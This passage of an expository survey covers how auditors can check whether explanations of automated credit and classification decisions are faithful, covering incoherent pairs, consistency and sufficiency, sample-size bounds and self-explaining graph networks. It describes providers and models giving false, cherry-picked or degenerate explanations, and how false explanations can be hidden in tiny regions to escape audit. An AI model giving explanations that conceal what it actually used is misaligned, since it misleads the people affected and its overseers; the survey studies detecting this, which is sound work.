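The numbers of pairs are calculated from the percentages. The figures in the last column correspond to 99.9% confidence, but Le Merrer and Trédan print them as the requirement for 99%, with the figures for age and employment switched. A tester who accepts 99% confidence needs about a third fewer pairs. The percentages are averages, and the results vary widely between networks; the 4.25% has a standard deviation of 3.13 points. Filling one hidden input with a random value changed the decision more often, in 8.09% of cases, but a provider may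 notice that the applicants are artificial and block the tester.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that detection is hard in practice. That is true for a lone applicant, who can't apply for a loan 107 times under different identities. Their conclusion is less convincing for a regulator that can query the model, since a few hundred queries are easy to run.

People who have only their letters are worse off than either, because they can't make up the second member of a pair and have to find someone who happens to match on the other 20 inputs. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare this to collecting a full set of coupons. If there are |X| possible applicants, users who don't coordinate need on the order of |X| log |X| letters to cover them all, which is about 14 million for a million applicants.

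An auditor doesn't need full coverage, though, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of letters. Ten thousand letters contain about 50 million pairs. If the 20 legitimate inputs were all yes-or-no and every combination were equally common, about 48 of those pairs would match, and at a rate of 4.25%, about two of the matching pairs would be contradictory. Real incomes and debts are exact amounts, so exact matches are much rarer. The auditor can group incomes into bands, but a contradictory pair is then no longer proof, because a model that uses only the legitimate inputs might well approve someone who earns $36,000 and refuse someone who earns $34,000. Pooling letters also requires people to share their savings and employment status with strangers.

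The more heavily the model discriminates, the greater the chance of finding a pair. If it decides on sex alone, any man and any woman are enough to expose it. For milder cases, Le Merrer and Trédan relate the chance to the gap in approval rates between two groups. Suppose the bank approves a share *P* of the favored group and αP of the other, and would still approve everyone it accepts from the second group if they belonged to the first. Two applicants who differ only in their group then get different decisions with probability *P*(1 − α). If *P* is 50% and α is 0.8, the threshold for suspecting discrimination under an American rule of thumb for employers, the probability is 10%, and testing 44 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding a contradiction.

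### Comparing people who got the same reason

Incoherent pairs involve only decisions, and the German credit experiment didn't use any explanations at all. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, also make use of the stated reasons. Two applicants then don't have to match on everything, because sharing a reason is enough to make them comparable. They define two properties:

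Consistency at x = Pr [ f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) ]

Sufficiency at x = Pr [ f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′ ]

Here e(x) is the explanation that applicant x received, and x′ is a random member of the population who meets the condition after the bar. Consistency is the share of people *given the same explanation* as x who also got the same decision. Sufficiency is the share of people *to whom the explanation applies* who got the same decision as x, whatever explanation they received. Averaging each measure over all applicants gives a figure for the provider. This is the same idea of sufficiency as in perturbation tests, but measured on real people, so the auditor doesn't have to alter any inputs.

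Consistency and sufficiency differ in one of their examples. They trained a model on Adult, a set of census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and used Anchors to explain a prediction of "no" for a 38-year-old farm worker. In the test data, 2,364 people got the same explanation, and the model predicted "no" for all of them, so consistency was 1.0. But the explanation applied to 7,438 people, and the model predicted "yes" for 389 of them, so sufficiency was 0.95. The consistency check did not include those 389 because they had received other explanations.

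With a stricter setting, Anchors added conditions to the explanation. The longer explanation applied to only 1,690 people, with 35 exceptions, and sufficiency rose to 0.98. When an explanation gives one answer for its whole region, as this one does, sufficiency at x is one minus the local loss.

To measure sufficiency, an auditor must be able to tell which people a reason applies to. The auditor can easily do this for "income under $35,000", but not for "income too low" without a cutoff. It is also unclear whom a list of SHAP scores applies to. If a provider words its reasons vaguely, the auditor can measure only consistency.

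Consistency is a weak test on its own. Lenders send reasons mainly to people they refuse, so everyone with the same letter has the same decision, and consistency is 1 even if every reason is false. SHAP is also perfectly consistent by design, because its scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two people with identical scores must have the same output. Even meaningless codes would pass if the bank used one for refusals and another for approvals. Such codes would be degenerate explanations, meaning that they encode the model's decision but contain nothing about what the model used to reach it.

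Consistency can also be high because most applicants get the same decision. If a bank refuses 90% of applicants and hands out reasons at random, two people with the same reason will get the same decision 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An auditor should compare the measured consistency with this baseline before counting it in the bank's favor.

### Estimating consistency from a sample of letters

Given n decisions with their explanations, Dasgupta and colleagues estimate either property as follows:

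M̂ = (1/n) × the sum, over all n applicants, of 1[ N_e > 1 ] × (N_e,f − 1) / (N_e − 1)

For consistency, N_e is the number of people in the sample with the same explanation as this applicant, and N_e,f is the number of those who got the same decision. Both counts include the applicant, so the formula subtracts 1 from each. The fraction is the share of other people with this explanation who got the same decision. The term 1[ N_e > 1 ] equals 1 if at least one other person has this explanation and 0 otherwise. For sufficiency, N_e is instead the number of people in the sample to whom the explanation applies.

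Suppose four applicants all receive the explanation "income too low", and the bank refuses three of them and approves the fourth. For each refused applicant, the bank also refused two of the other three, which gives 2/3. For the approved applicant, the bank approved none of the other three, which gives 0. The estimate is the average, (2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Counting pairs gives the same result, since three of the six pairs have the same decision.

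If only one person in the sample has a certain explanation, that person adds 0 to the sum, exactly as if everyone else had contradicted the explanation. The estimate therefore tends to be too low, and how much too low depends on how often explanations repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this limit on the mean squared error:

Error ≤ 4/n + ( the sum, over all explanations π, of p(π) × e^(−(n−1)q(π)) )²

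The first term reflects chance variation in the sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The second reflects explanations that appear once or never. In the second term, p(π) is the share of people who receive explanation π, q(π) is the share to whom it applies (when the measure is consistency, the two are equal), and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

If a bank uses 100 equally common explanations, 500 letters bring the limit for consistency down to about 0.008, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.09. If it uses 10,000, the same 500 letters leave the limit above 0.9, and the auditor learns nothing from it, because most of the letters give an explanation that no other letter in the sample gives. The sample size the auditor needs grows in proportion to the number of distinct explanations, so a bank that picks from a short list of standard reasons is much easier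 to check than one that writes a personal reason for everyone.

When every explanation the auditor sees is unique, no estimator can work. To prove this, Dasgupta and colleagues imagine two providers with the same model and infinitely many applicants. One gives each applicant a different explanation, so no two applicants share an explanation but get different decisions, and both consistency and sufficiency are 1. The other pairs applicants who got opposite decisions and gives both members of each pair the same explanation, so both properties are 0.5. A finite random sample will practically never include both members of a pair, so the auditor sees only unique explanations from either provider.

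With a finite population, the problem is less absolute but still severe. A random sample of 1,000 from a million applicants would contain 0.5 complete couples on average. Explanations also seldom repeat when they cover continuous regions whose borders differ slightly for each person, though these regions may overlap. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculate how many cases an auditor needs in this situation.

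### How the estimates turned out

Dasgupta and colleagues tested their estimator on a linear model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. Because the model was linear, they knew which words affected its verdicts. They compared four methods of explaining a verdict by highlighting words, using five samples of 1,000 reviews.

| What the explanation highlights | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
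|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word of the review | 0 | 0 |

The first three rank as one would hope, but the numbers are too low. With two possible verdicts, true consistency can't be less than 0.5, because even in an evenly split group, two members share a verdict half the time. The 0.37 for the first word must therefore be partly due to words that appeared only once. The error is largest in the last row. Highlighting the whole review determines the verdict completely, so both properties are really 1. The estimator returned 0 because no two reviews were identical, which is not a sign of unfaithfulness.

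They measured this effect directly with decision trees that served as both model and explanation, so the true value was always 1. On the Adult data, very few cases gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 leaves, and therefore 64 possible explanations. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate took 4,300 cases to reach even 0.9.

SHAP scores almost never repeat exactly, so Dasgupta and colleagues tried making them coarser. This table shows estimated consistency on six datasets for the full scores, the scores cut to one decimal place, and only the signs of the five largest scores.

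| Dataset | Full scores | One decimal | Signs of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Chess endgames | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Medieval handwriting | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Adult (income) | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Forest cover | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

The true value for the full scores is 1, as explained above, so the first column is almost entirely error. Coarser scores give more usable estimates, but no method is best in every case, and the estimates apply to the coarser scores rather than the ones the provider sent. Trying several roundings and reporting the best result would also bias the audit.

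Which explanation method is most consistent can also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups, one with a much larger share of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in the group with fewer high earners (0.934), and SHAP had the highest in the group with more (0.885). The researchers advise testing explanations on the population that will receive them. This is difficult for a consumer group, because the members who send in their letters are probably not typical of the bank's applicants.

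### An early attempt to catch altered explanations

Two years before that framework, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tried to train machines to detect false explanations. They used small neural networks that classified movie reviews and scientific abstracts, with explanations that gave each word a score. They made some explanations false by leaving out certain words or distorting the scores.

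They also tested people on movie reviews, sometimes reversing the verdict and supplying an explanation to match. They recruited 200 participants online and kept the 140 who had answered with some care. Each participant saw 25 reviews and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the verdict was correct. The average was 3.74 for true verdicts and 3.58 for reversed ones, a statistically significant but tiny difference, even though participants could read the reviews themselves.

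A network trained on labeled examples of true and false output did better. It was right more than 90% of the time once the changes were large enough, but seldom more than 60% when they were very small. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. An outside auditor would rarely have such labels, so Schneider and colleagues also trained 35 models to imitate the provider's decisions, produced honest explanations of those models, and checked whether the provider's explanations stood out from these. This method reliably detected even small omissions, but it caught every model with distorted scores only when the distortion was as large as 80% of a score in either direction.

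The only data an auditor needs from the provider for the imitation method are decisions and explanations. But the auditor must also know which explanation method the provider claims to use and roughly what kind of model it runs. If the imitations vary widely, that variation hides the differences that deception causes. Schneider and colleagues tested only simple alterations on networks that were small even at the time, so their percentages are mostly of historical interest.

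Their theoretical results have held up better. One is essentially the argument about incoherent pairs. If two inputs differ only in a word that the provider claims is irrelevant, and the decisions differ, the claim is false. Another is that some lies can't be detected. If a provider always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and gives explanations to match, nobody without independent knowledge of cats and dogs can find the error.

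### When no contradiction turns up

If an auditor draws 300 random pairs of applicants who were given the same reason and finds no conflicting decisions, then fewer than 1% of such pairs probably conflict, by the same arithmetic as in the zip-code test. This estimate applies only to applicants like those in the sample, and the test can't detect faults that produce no conflict.

An explanation can be true but selective. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender that claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes. It tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. That is true, but so is the shorter explanation that she would have got it if she were a man. By its own standard, the lender should have given her the second explanation, so Hinns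 and colleagues call the first cherry-picked. Because the first explanation is true, the decisions and explanations other applicants receive may not contradict it.

An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding a single better counterfactual. To rule out cherry-picking, the auditor would have to show that no better one exists, which can mean examining every possible explanation for the person concerned. Hinns and colleagues show that an auditor who has only the explanations, and knows nothing about the model or the method behind them, can't do this.

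An auditor can learn more from decisions and explanations if the provider has committed to a simple kind of model. In a linear model with income and sex as inputs, more income either always helps or always hurts. If one letter tells a woman that she needed to earn more and another tells a man that he needed to earn less, no linear model could have produced both. Banks have long used linear scorecards, but Hinns and colleagues point out that they do so by custom and that the law doesn't require it.

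Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg warn that even a provider whose simple rules closely match its model can choose those rules to mislead in some other way. An auditor who finds no contradictions in a thousand letters can report that result and how many comparisons the letters allowed, but can't certify that the explanations are faithful.

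## How many cases must an auditor see?

Explanations rarely repeat when each one comes with its own region, but the regions can overlap. If the bank tells one applicant that its model refuses people who earn under $35,000 and owe over $10,000, an auditor can check the letter against every other applicant who fits that description. The number of applicants the auditor needs depends mainly on the size of the regions. It is in the thousands for large regions and exceeds the world's population for very small ones.

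### The audit in five steps

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg set up the audit as follows:

1. The auditor chooses the threshold γ, the local loss at which an explanation counts as bad.
2. A random sample of n people comes from the population, each drawn independently.
3. The provider runs its model on all of them and reports the decisions.
4. The provider gives an explanation for each person, consisting of a region and a simple rule.
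5. The auditor estimates the explainability loss L_γ, the share of all explanations that are bad.

The auditor receives only the n people's details, the decisions and the explanations. The auditor can't query the provider freely and doesn't know how it produces the explanations.

No estimate from a sample is exact, so the definition of success has three tolerances. With probability at least 1 − δ, the auditor's estimate A must satisfy:

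L_γ(1+ε₁) − ε₂ ≤ A ≤ L_γ(1−ε₁) + ε₂

The tolerance ε₂ is a margin of error on the share of bad explanations. The tolerance ε₁ is a margin around γ, the local loss above which an explanation counts as bad. With γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.1, an explanation with a local loss between 0.09 and 0.11 can count as good or bad. Without this margin, an auditor would need an enormous sample to tell an explanation that is wrong on 9.99% of its region from one that is wrong on 10.01%, and the difference has little practical importance.

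### From an estimate to a verdict

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg provide only the estimate, but an auditor can derive a verdict from it using their definition and simple arithmetic. Suppose a regulator allows at most 5% bad explanations, and the auditor uses the tolerances above and ε₂ = 0.01.

| Estimate | What follows, with probability 1 − δ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4% or less | At most 5% of explanations have a local loss of 0.11 or more | Accept |
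| Between 4% and 6% | Neither of the other two conclusions | None |
| More than 6% | More than 5% of explanations have a local loss of 0.09 or more | Reject |

For some providers, even an estimate outside the middle band does little to show whether to accept or reject them. If a provider's explanations all have a local loss of 0.095, none reaches 0.1, so the true L_γ is zero. But all of them reach 0.09 and none reaches 0.11, so the definition permits any estimate from 0% to 100%, and two competent auditors could reach opposite decisions. An auditor should therefore state an acceptance in terms of the looser threshold, 0.11, and a rejection in terms of the stricter one, 0.09. Smaller tolerances narrow the band but require more cases.

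### What a simple algorithm needs

The number of cases depends on the size of the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of the population that falls inside one explanation's region its local mass, and the smallest local mass of any explanation the *locality*, written λ (lambda):

λ = the minimum, over all people x, of Pr [ x′ in R_x ]

Here x′ is a random member of the population and R_x is the region in x's explanation. If one applicant's region covers 10% of the population and another's covers 0.1%, the locality is at most 0.001. Locality does not measure quality, because a region that covers everyone would need a rule as complicated as the model, and an explanation whose region contains only the applicant adds nothing to the decision.

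They then prove that a simple method works if the sample is large enough. The auditor splits the sample into two parts and tests the explanations of people in the first part, using people in the second as test cases. For each person in the first part, the auditor finds everyone in the second who falls in that person's region and calculates the share of them on whom the rule and the model disagree. If the share is above γ, the explanation is bad. If too few people fall in the region, the auditor leaves the explanation out. The estimate is the number of bad explanations divided by the number tested. The auditor needs only the details and decisions of people in the second part, not their explanations.

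Without constants and logarithms, the required sample is:

n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

The first term is the number of explanations to test, and the second is the number of test cases. With γ = ε₁ = 0.1, the auditor must estimate each local loss to within γε₁ = 0.01, or one percentage point. That takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 people inside the region. Only a share λ of random people, called the locality, land in the smallest region, so the auditor needs 10,000/λ people in total. If λ is 0.1, that is about 100,000 people. If λ is 3⁻¹⁹, or roughly one in 1.2 billion, it is about 10¹³, more than a thousand times the world's population.

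These figures are rough. With ε₂ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the full formula for a locality of 0.1 gives 10.8 million cases instead of 100,000. Part of the increase is real, because the auditor needs about 52,000 people per region to be confident about so many explanations at once. The rest comes from a loose step in the proof, and calculating directly with the binomial distribution reduces the total to about 530,000.

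The auditor also doesn't know the locality beforehand. If the sample is too small for some regions, the algorithm drops those explanations, so if a bank attached tiny regions to its false letters, those letters wouldn't be counted. An auditor who uses this method should report how many explanations it dropped.

### Why no auditor can manage with far fewer

All of this describes one algorithm, and a cleverer auditor might need less data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that there is a limit. For any auditor, almost any population and any small enough locality λ, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate falls outside the tolerances with probability at least one third, if the number of cases is no more than:

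c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small tolerances the exponent is close to 1, so the limit is on the order of 1/λ. The explanations that defeat the auditor can be simple. Each gives a range for every input and one answer for everyone whose inputs fall within those ranges, which is the form Anchors uses.

This is partly because, with fewer than 1/λ people, a typical small region contains nobody except the applicant. That isn't a proof, since an auditor with only one or two test cases per region might still combine weak evidence from thousands of regions. To rule this out, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct two kinds of model that produce the same data but have different values of L_γ.

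A small version of the construction has two models. The explanation for every region is that the model approves everyone in it. The first model refuses 4% of people in a randomly chosen half of the regions and 20% in the other half. The second refuses 12% in every region. With a threshold of 0.1, half of the explanations are bad for the first model and all of them are bad for the second. If the auditor has one test case in each region, the chance that it contradicts the explanation is 12% under either model, because 12 is the average of 4 and 20. Even a million regions with one case each would look the same under both models. The auditor needs a second case in the same region to tell the models apart, because both cases contradict the explanation with probability 2.08% under the first model and 1.44% under the second.

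The full proof uses two longer lists of refusal rates that have the same average and the same averages of their squares, cubes and higher powers. Each additional match makes one more case per region uninformative. With both tolerances at 0.01, each list has 24 rates. Twelve are above the threshold in one list and 13 in the other, so L_γ is about 50% or about 54%, and no estimate can be within one percentage point of both. Up to 23 cases in a region give no information about which list the model follows, so the auditor needs at least 24 cases from some region. In a population divided into regions of size λ, that takes a sample on the order of 1/λ.

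For a locality of 3⁻¹⁹ and these tolerances, the constants in the proof guarantee the one-in-three risk of failure only up to about 8 million cases. Those constants are conservative, and working out the same counting argument directly for these values extends the guarantee to nearly 900 million cases, not far from 1/λ.

The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the first term of the upper bound, which adds 100 cases at ε₂ = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε₂ = 0.01.

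| Locality | Algorithm, ε₁ = 0.1 | Algorithm, ε₁ = 0.5 | Order of the lower bound, 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 1/32 | 320,000 | 12,800 | 32 |
| 3⁻⁹ | 200 million | 8 million | 20,000 |
| 3⁻¹⁹ | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |

With ε₁ = 0.5, explanations with a local loss between 0.05 and 0.15 may count as either faithful or unfaithful. An auditor looking for letters that are simply false can accept this imprecision, and it reduces the number of cases needed by a factor of 25.

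The last column shows only how the lower bound grows. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48 and γ to be below 1/3, and an appendix also requires λ to be smaller than ε₂². With ε₂ = 0.01, the theorem covers only localities below one in 10,000, so it does not apply to an audit in which every region holds 10% of the population.

The population must also be "non-degenerate", which means every person must have at least one input value that practically nobody else shares, such as a body weight measured without rounding. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider this a mild condition that most practical datasets meet. Bank records with rounded incomes and categories may strictly fail it, and then regions can't shrink without limit. For example, if a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs and every combination is equally common, no region can hold less than about a millionth of the population.

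The construction is unrealistic in one respect: some refused applicants receive an explanation that the model approves everyone like them, which any auditor would reject on sight. But the argument doesn't seem to depend on this. If each explanation instead repeated the applicant's own decision, the auditor would learn nothing new from it, because they had already seen the decision.

The lower bound also applies only to L_γ, and estimating the average local loss can take far fewer cases. In the small example, the average is 12% for both models, and one case per region is enough to find it. If every region holds 3⁻¹⁹ of the population, then in a sample of 4 million people, one person falls in another's region about 14,000 times. That would be enough to estimate the average to within about a percentage point, whereas estimating L_γ could take a billion people.

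A very low average local loss also limits L_γ. If the average is 0.002, at most 2% of explanations can have a loss of 0.1 or more. An auditor could therefore accept a provider with excellent explanations after seeing a fraction of the cases needed in the worst case, as long as the regions are about equal in size. If they aren't, the explanations with the smallest regions barely affect the average, and a dishonest provider could hide false explanations by giving them small regions.

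### Three spheres

Whether this matters in practice depends on how small the regions real explanations cover are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg begin with an artificial population in which a good explanation can cover only an extremely small region.

Each person is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each input. A third of the population lies on a sphere of radius 1, a third on a slightly smaller sphere inside it, and a third on a slightly larger one around it. The model refuses everyone on the middle sphere and approves everyone else. An explanation is a ball around the applicant and a linear rule, which divides the ball with a flat boundary and gives one answer on each side.

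The theorem shows that, for any applicant on the outer sphere, either the explanation has a local loss of at least 1/6 or its region holds at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is one person in 81 for five inputs (the smallest number the proof covers), about one in 20,000 for ten, and 3⁻¹⁹ for 20, as calculated earlier.

In the proof, any ball that holds more than 3^(1−d) of the population covers a wide, curved cap of at least one sphere. It then also covers nearly equal caps of two neighboring spheres, on which the model gives opposite answers, and these two caps hold at least half of the people in the ball. To classify both a person on the middle sphere and their nearest neighbor on the other sphere correctly, the flat boundary must pass through the narrow gap between them. Because the gap is curved, the boundary can do this for at most about a third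 of such pairs. It misclassifies at least one person in each remaining pair, so its error is at least a third on the two caps and at least a sixth over the whole ball.

The example is extreme. With 20 inputs, the outer gap is less than a millionth of the radius and the inner gap is about two trillionths. Nobody records incomes and debts that precisely. The German credit data also have 20 inputs per person, but the theorem doesn't imply that a linear explanation of a credit model needs a region as small as one in a billion.

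### How local are real explanations?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg offer arguments, but no measurements, about the methods people use. They start with gradient-based methods, which measure how fast the model's output changes as each input changes slightly. Each explanation can be read as a linear rule that holds in a small ball, so the example of the three spheres suggests that the regions where these explanations hold shrink exponentially with the number of inputs.

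They expect the same for images. SmoothGrad, one such method, produces a map of the pixels that mattered, and the map closely follows the outline of that particular picture. They expect the implied linear rule to fail on almost every other natural image, so the region where it holds must be tiny. They make a similar argument about LIME, whose developers also judged its explanations of images by eye.

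Anchors is different because, for tables of data, it is designed to find a large region. For images, it uses a modified measure based on pasting parts of the picture onto other pictures. These composites fall in the region but don't look like anything a camera would produce, so the share of real images in the region is again extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few inputs, but probably not for high-dimensional data. They say that examples like the three spheres also exist for Anchors, but don't work one out.

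The argument is convincing for images, since two photographs seldom share even a few exact pixel values. For tables, published figures allow a rough check. Dasgupta and colleagues report two Anchors explanations for a farm worker, which applied to 7,438 and 1,690 people in the test data. The whole Adult dataset has 48,842 records, so the explanations covered at least 15% and 3.5% of the people tested. Other explanations may cover smaller shares, but these two cover far more than one in a billion.

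For such rules, the number of cases an auditor needs depends on how many inputs the explanation restricts, not how many the model has. A ball restricts all of them. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study explanations that name at most k yes-or-no features, and their analysis includes a lower limit on how many cases match such an explanation. If all combinations of features are equally common, a rule with five features matches at least 1/32 of cases, whether the model has 20 inputs or 2,000. Real features are neither independent nor equally common, so a rule with five rare conditions could still match almost nobody. But an adverse action notice has room for only about four reasons. If a bank stated them as definite conditions that many applicants meet, the table above suggests that an auditor would need several hundred thousand cases, or about 13,000 with the looser tolerance.

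### How far the negative result reaches

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that collectives of users, such as applicants organized by a consumer group, are never in a position to audit explanations, but their theorems support a narrower claim. The lower bound applies to the worst case, in which somebody has chosen the model and the explanations to defeat the auditor. Assuming the worst case is a reasonable precaution against a provider with an interest in deceiving, but the bound doesn't show that every audit with few cases fails. Their upper bound and their remarks on Anchors allow for audits of tables with few inputs. A large lender handles enough applications for the 100,000-case example, although persuading 100,000 applicants to share their letters would be difficult.

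Both bounds also assume a random sample of the population, and the members of a consumer group are not a random sample. If the bank refused most of them, they will underrepresent regions that contain mainly approved applicants.

An auditor who could query the model freely could make up applicants and place all of them inside one region, however few real people fall there. The 18,400 or so cases that Yadav and colleagues' bound requires for one explanation would then be enough for a region of any size. But the made-up applicants must resemble the real ones in that region, because the local loss is defined over real people. This is hard to ensure when the region is so small that the auditor has never seen anyone from it.

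The theorems don't apply when a bank sends SHAP scores, but an auditor still can't begin this kind of check, because the scores don't specify a region or a rule.

### A finer measure than locality

Locality is a crude measure because a single tiny region makes its value tiny. By this measure, a bank with a million ordinary explanations and one extremely local one would be nearly impossible to audit. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) provides a more precise measure. It gives every person a neighborhood, which can be any set of people that includes them. A learning algorithm receives a random sample of people, along with the model's decisions about them, and has to predict the average decision in each person's neighborhood.

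For an explanation that gives one answer for its whole region, this means predicting the local loss. For example, if a letter states that the model refuses everyone in the region, the local loss is the approval rate there. Bressan and colleagues point out that their results therefore apply directly to audits of Anchors explanations.

Their measure counts people who are separate from each other, in the sense that none of them falls in another's neighborhood. Two numbers decide how hard the problem is:

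- α₁ is the size of the largest separate group for which the models under consideration could produce every possible combination of decisions.
- α₂ is the size of the largest separate group in which everyone has at least one neighbor with the opposite decision.

Bressan and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn the averages from a finite sample, whose size doesn't depend on the population, if and only if α₁ and α₂ are both finite. Up to logarithmic factors, the required sample size grows as (α₁ + α₂)/ε, where ε is the permitted mean squared error. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better.

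If the population splits into regions that don't overlap and each holds a share λ, a separate group has at most 1/λ members. An error of one percentage point corresponds to ε = 0.0001, so the number of cases is about 10,000/λ, which agrees well with the earlier result. Bressan and colleagues regard their theorem as further evidence that audits require many cases when regions are small. But their task is harder than the auditor's in one respect, because it requires a good prediction for nearly every person, while the auditor estimates L_γ, a single number for the provider. Their lower bound therefore doesn't show that an auditor needs 10,000/λ cases to estimate L_γ.

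Their theory also identifies easier situations. If, for any two people, at least one falls in the other's neighborhood, then no separate group has more than one member, and about 1/ε cases are enough however intricately the neighborhoods overlap. They also show that tiny regions are rare when separate groups are small. The share of people whose region holds at most λ of the population is no more than 2λ times the size of the largest separate group. If that group has 100 members, at most 2% of people can have a region that holds 0.01% of the population or less. An auditor could leave out those people's explanations, disclose the omission, and still report on at least 98% of people.

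They also show that even an algorithm that knows the model completely may need a large sample, because the average in a neighborhood also depends on which cases fall in it. An auditor with the bank's source code but no data on its applicants, for example, might still have to see many cases.

The main theorem assumes fixed neighborhoods, but an extension covers neighborhoods that vary with the model, as a provider's regions do. The case of linear rules remains open, so the new measure doesn't yet apply to LIME or gradient-based explanations.

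### Guaranteed and practical sample sizes

Sample sizes that come with a proof are often far larger than the ones that work in practice. Koriche and colleagues measured this gap for the related problem of finding a short linear explanation of a decision by querying the model freely on variations of the case. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, they judge an explanation by how often the model's answer changes among cases that the explanation can't distinguish from the original. This measure is close to the local loss.

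Koriche and colleagues' theorem requires about 2.9 million samples for 95% confidence when explanations have five features, the model has 100 inputs and the tolerance is 0.1. Far fewer were enough in experiments with neural networks. The error stopped falling at about 1,000 samples on data about California house prices and student grades, and at about 5,000 on Adult and COMPAS. For Adult with a tolerance of 0.01, the guarantee for the faster of their two methods requires about 10¹¹ samples. The formula for their slower, exact method gives about 240 million, still tens of thousands of times more than the experiments needed. They explain that the guarantee has to hold for every possible short explanation and for the least favorable data at the same time, and the experiments involved neither.

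The upper bound for audits is probably pessimistic in the same way when the provider is honest. But Koriche and colleagues produced the explanations themselves, for models that nobody had designed to mislead them, while an auditor faces a provider that controls both the model and the explanations. An auditor also can't just add cases until the estimate stops changing, as one might after seeing these experiments. In the example with two models and one test case per region, the share of contradictions would settle at 12% as the auditor added regions, but the auditor still couldn't tell whether half or all of the explanations were bad.

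## Do standard faithfulness measures reject explanations known to be false?

A large sample helps an auditor only if the test applied to each explanation can distinguish false explanations from true ones. Researchers have proposed many such tests, but the tests are hard to check because nobody normally knows which of a model's explanations are false. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to give false explanations, counted how many each test rejected, and found that some standard tests rejected almost none.

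### Networks that select their own explanations

The models are graph neural networks. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, such as a code for the chemical element. The network then works in rounds, each time combining every node's numbers with those of its neighbors. After two rounds, a node's numbers reflect everything up to two edges away. To classify the whole graph, for example by whether a molecule causes mutations, the network pools the numbers from all the nodes and computes an answer from them.

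With an ordinary network, a separate program searches for an explanation after the decision. A self-explaining network produces the explanation on the way to its answer, in two parts. The extractor *e* takes the whole graph G and gives each node a relevance score between 0 and 1. The nodes with high scores form the explanation R. The classifier *g* then predicts the answer from R:

f(G) = g(e(G))

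This design does not guarantee faithful explanations, even though the classifier is meant to work only from the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that several popular designs give unselected parts of the graph a small weight instead of none, so information from those parts can still reach the classifier. Even when the classifier receives only the explanation, the extractor receives the whole graph, so it can compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of nodes.

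### When the best possible model explains nothing

Azzolin and colleagues built a simple dataset to show this, called RBGV after its four colors. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node that aren't connected to anything. The correct answer is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. The green and violet nodes are in every graph, so they give no clue to the answer. Yet the following model is always right:

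- The extractor selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise.
- The classifier answers 0 for green and 1 for violet. For anything else it returns 0.5, meaning that it is completely unsure.

The model counts red and blue nodes, but its explanations mention only green or violet. These explanations are degenerate. A bank's system could similarly use meaningless codes, giving "signature" as the reason for every refusal and "date" for every approval, even though every loan application has both.

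Azzolin and colleagues generalize the example in their Theorem 1. They define an anchor set as a set of nodes, one for each possible answer, that appear in every graph. If the data have an anchor set, five published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can achieve the best possible value of their training objective even when every explanation is a single anchor node. The theorem assumes that the graph fully determines the correct answer, that the extractor's scores are all-or-nothing, and that explanations are never empty.

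The proof is easiest to follow for SMGNN. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

Loss = prediction error + λ₁ × (share of nodes selected) + λ₂ × (indecision of the scores)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. If the extractor encodes the answer in one anchor node, the prediction error is zero, and so is the indecision, because every score is either 0 or 1. The selected share is one node out of all the nodes in the graph, the smallest possible for an explanation that isn't empty. Therefore, no other model can have a lower loss. In a graph with three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet, the anchor-node explanation has a loss of λ₁/7, while one that listed every red and blue node would have a loss of 5λ₁/7. Developers add the penalty on the selected share to keep explanations short, but here it favors an uninformative explanation.

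The model's accuracy shows that these explanations are false. If the model had used only the green and violet nodes, it would have had the same information about every graph and could only have guessed. Since it is always right, it must have used something the explanation leaves out. The colors are also interchangeable. A model that selected violet for 0 and green for 1 would be just as accurate, so nobody could learn from the data which color should go with which answer.

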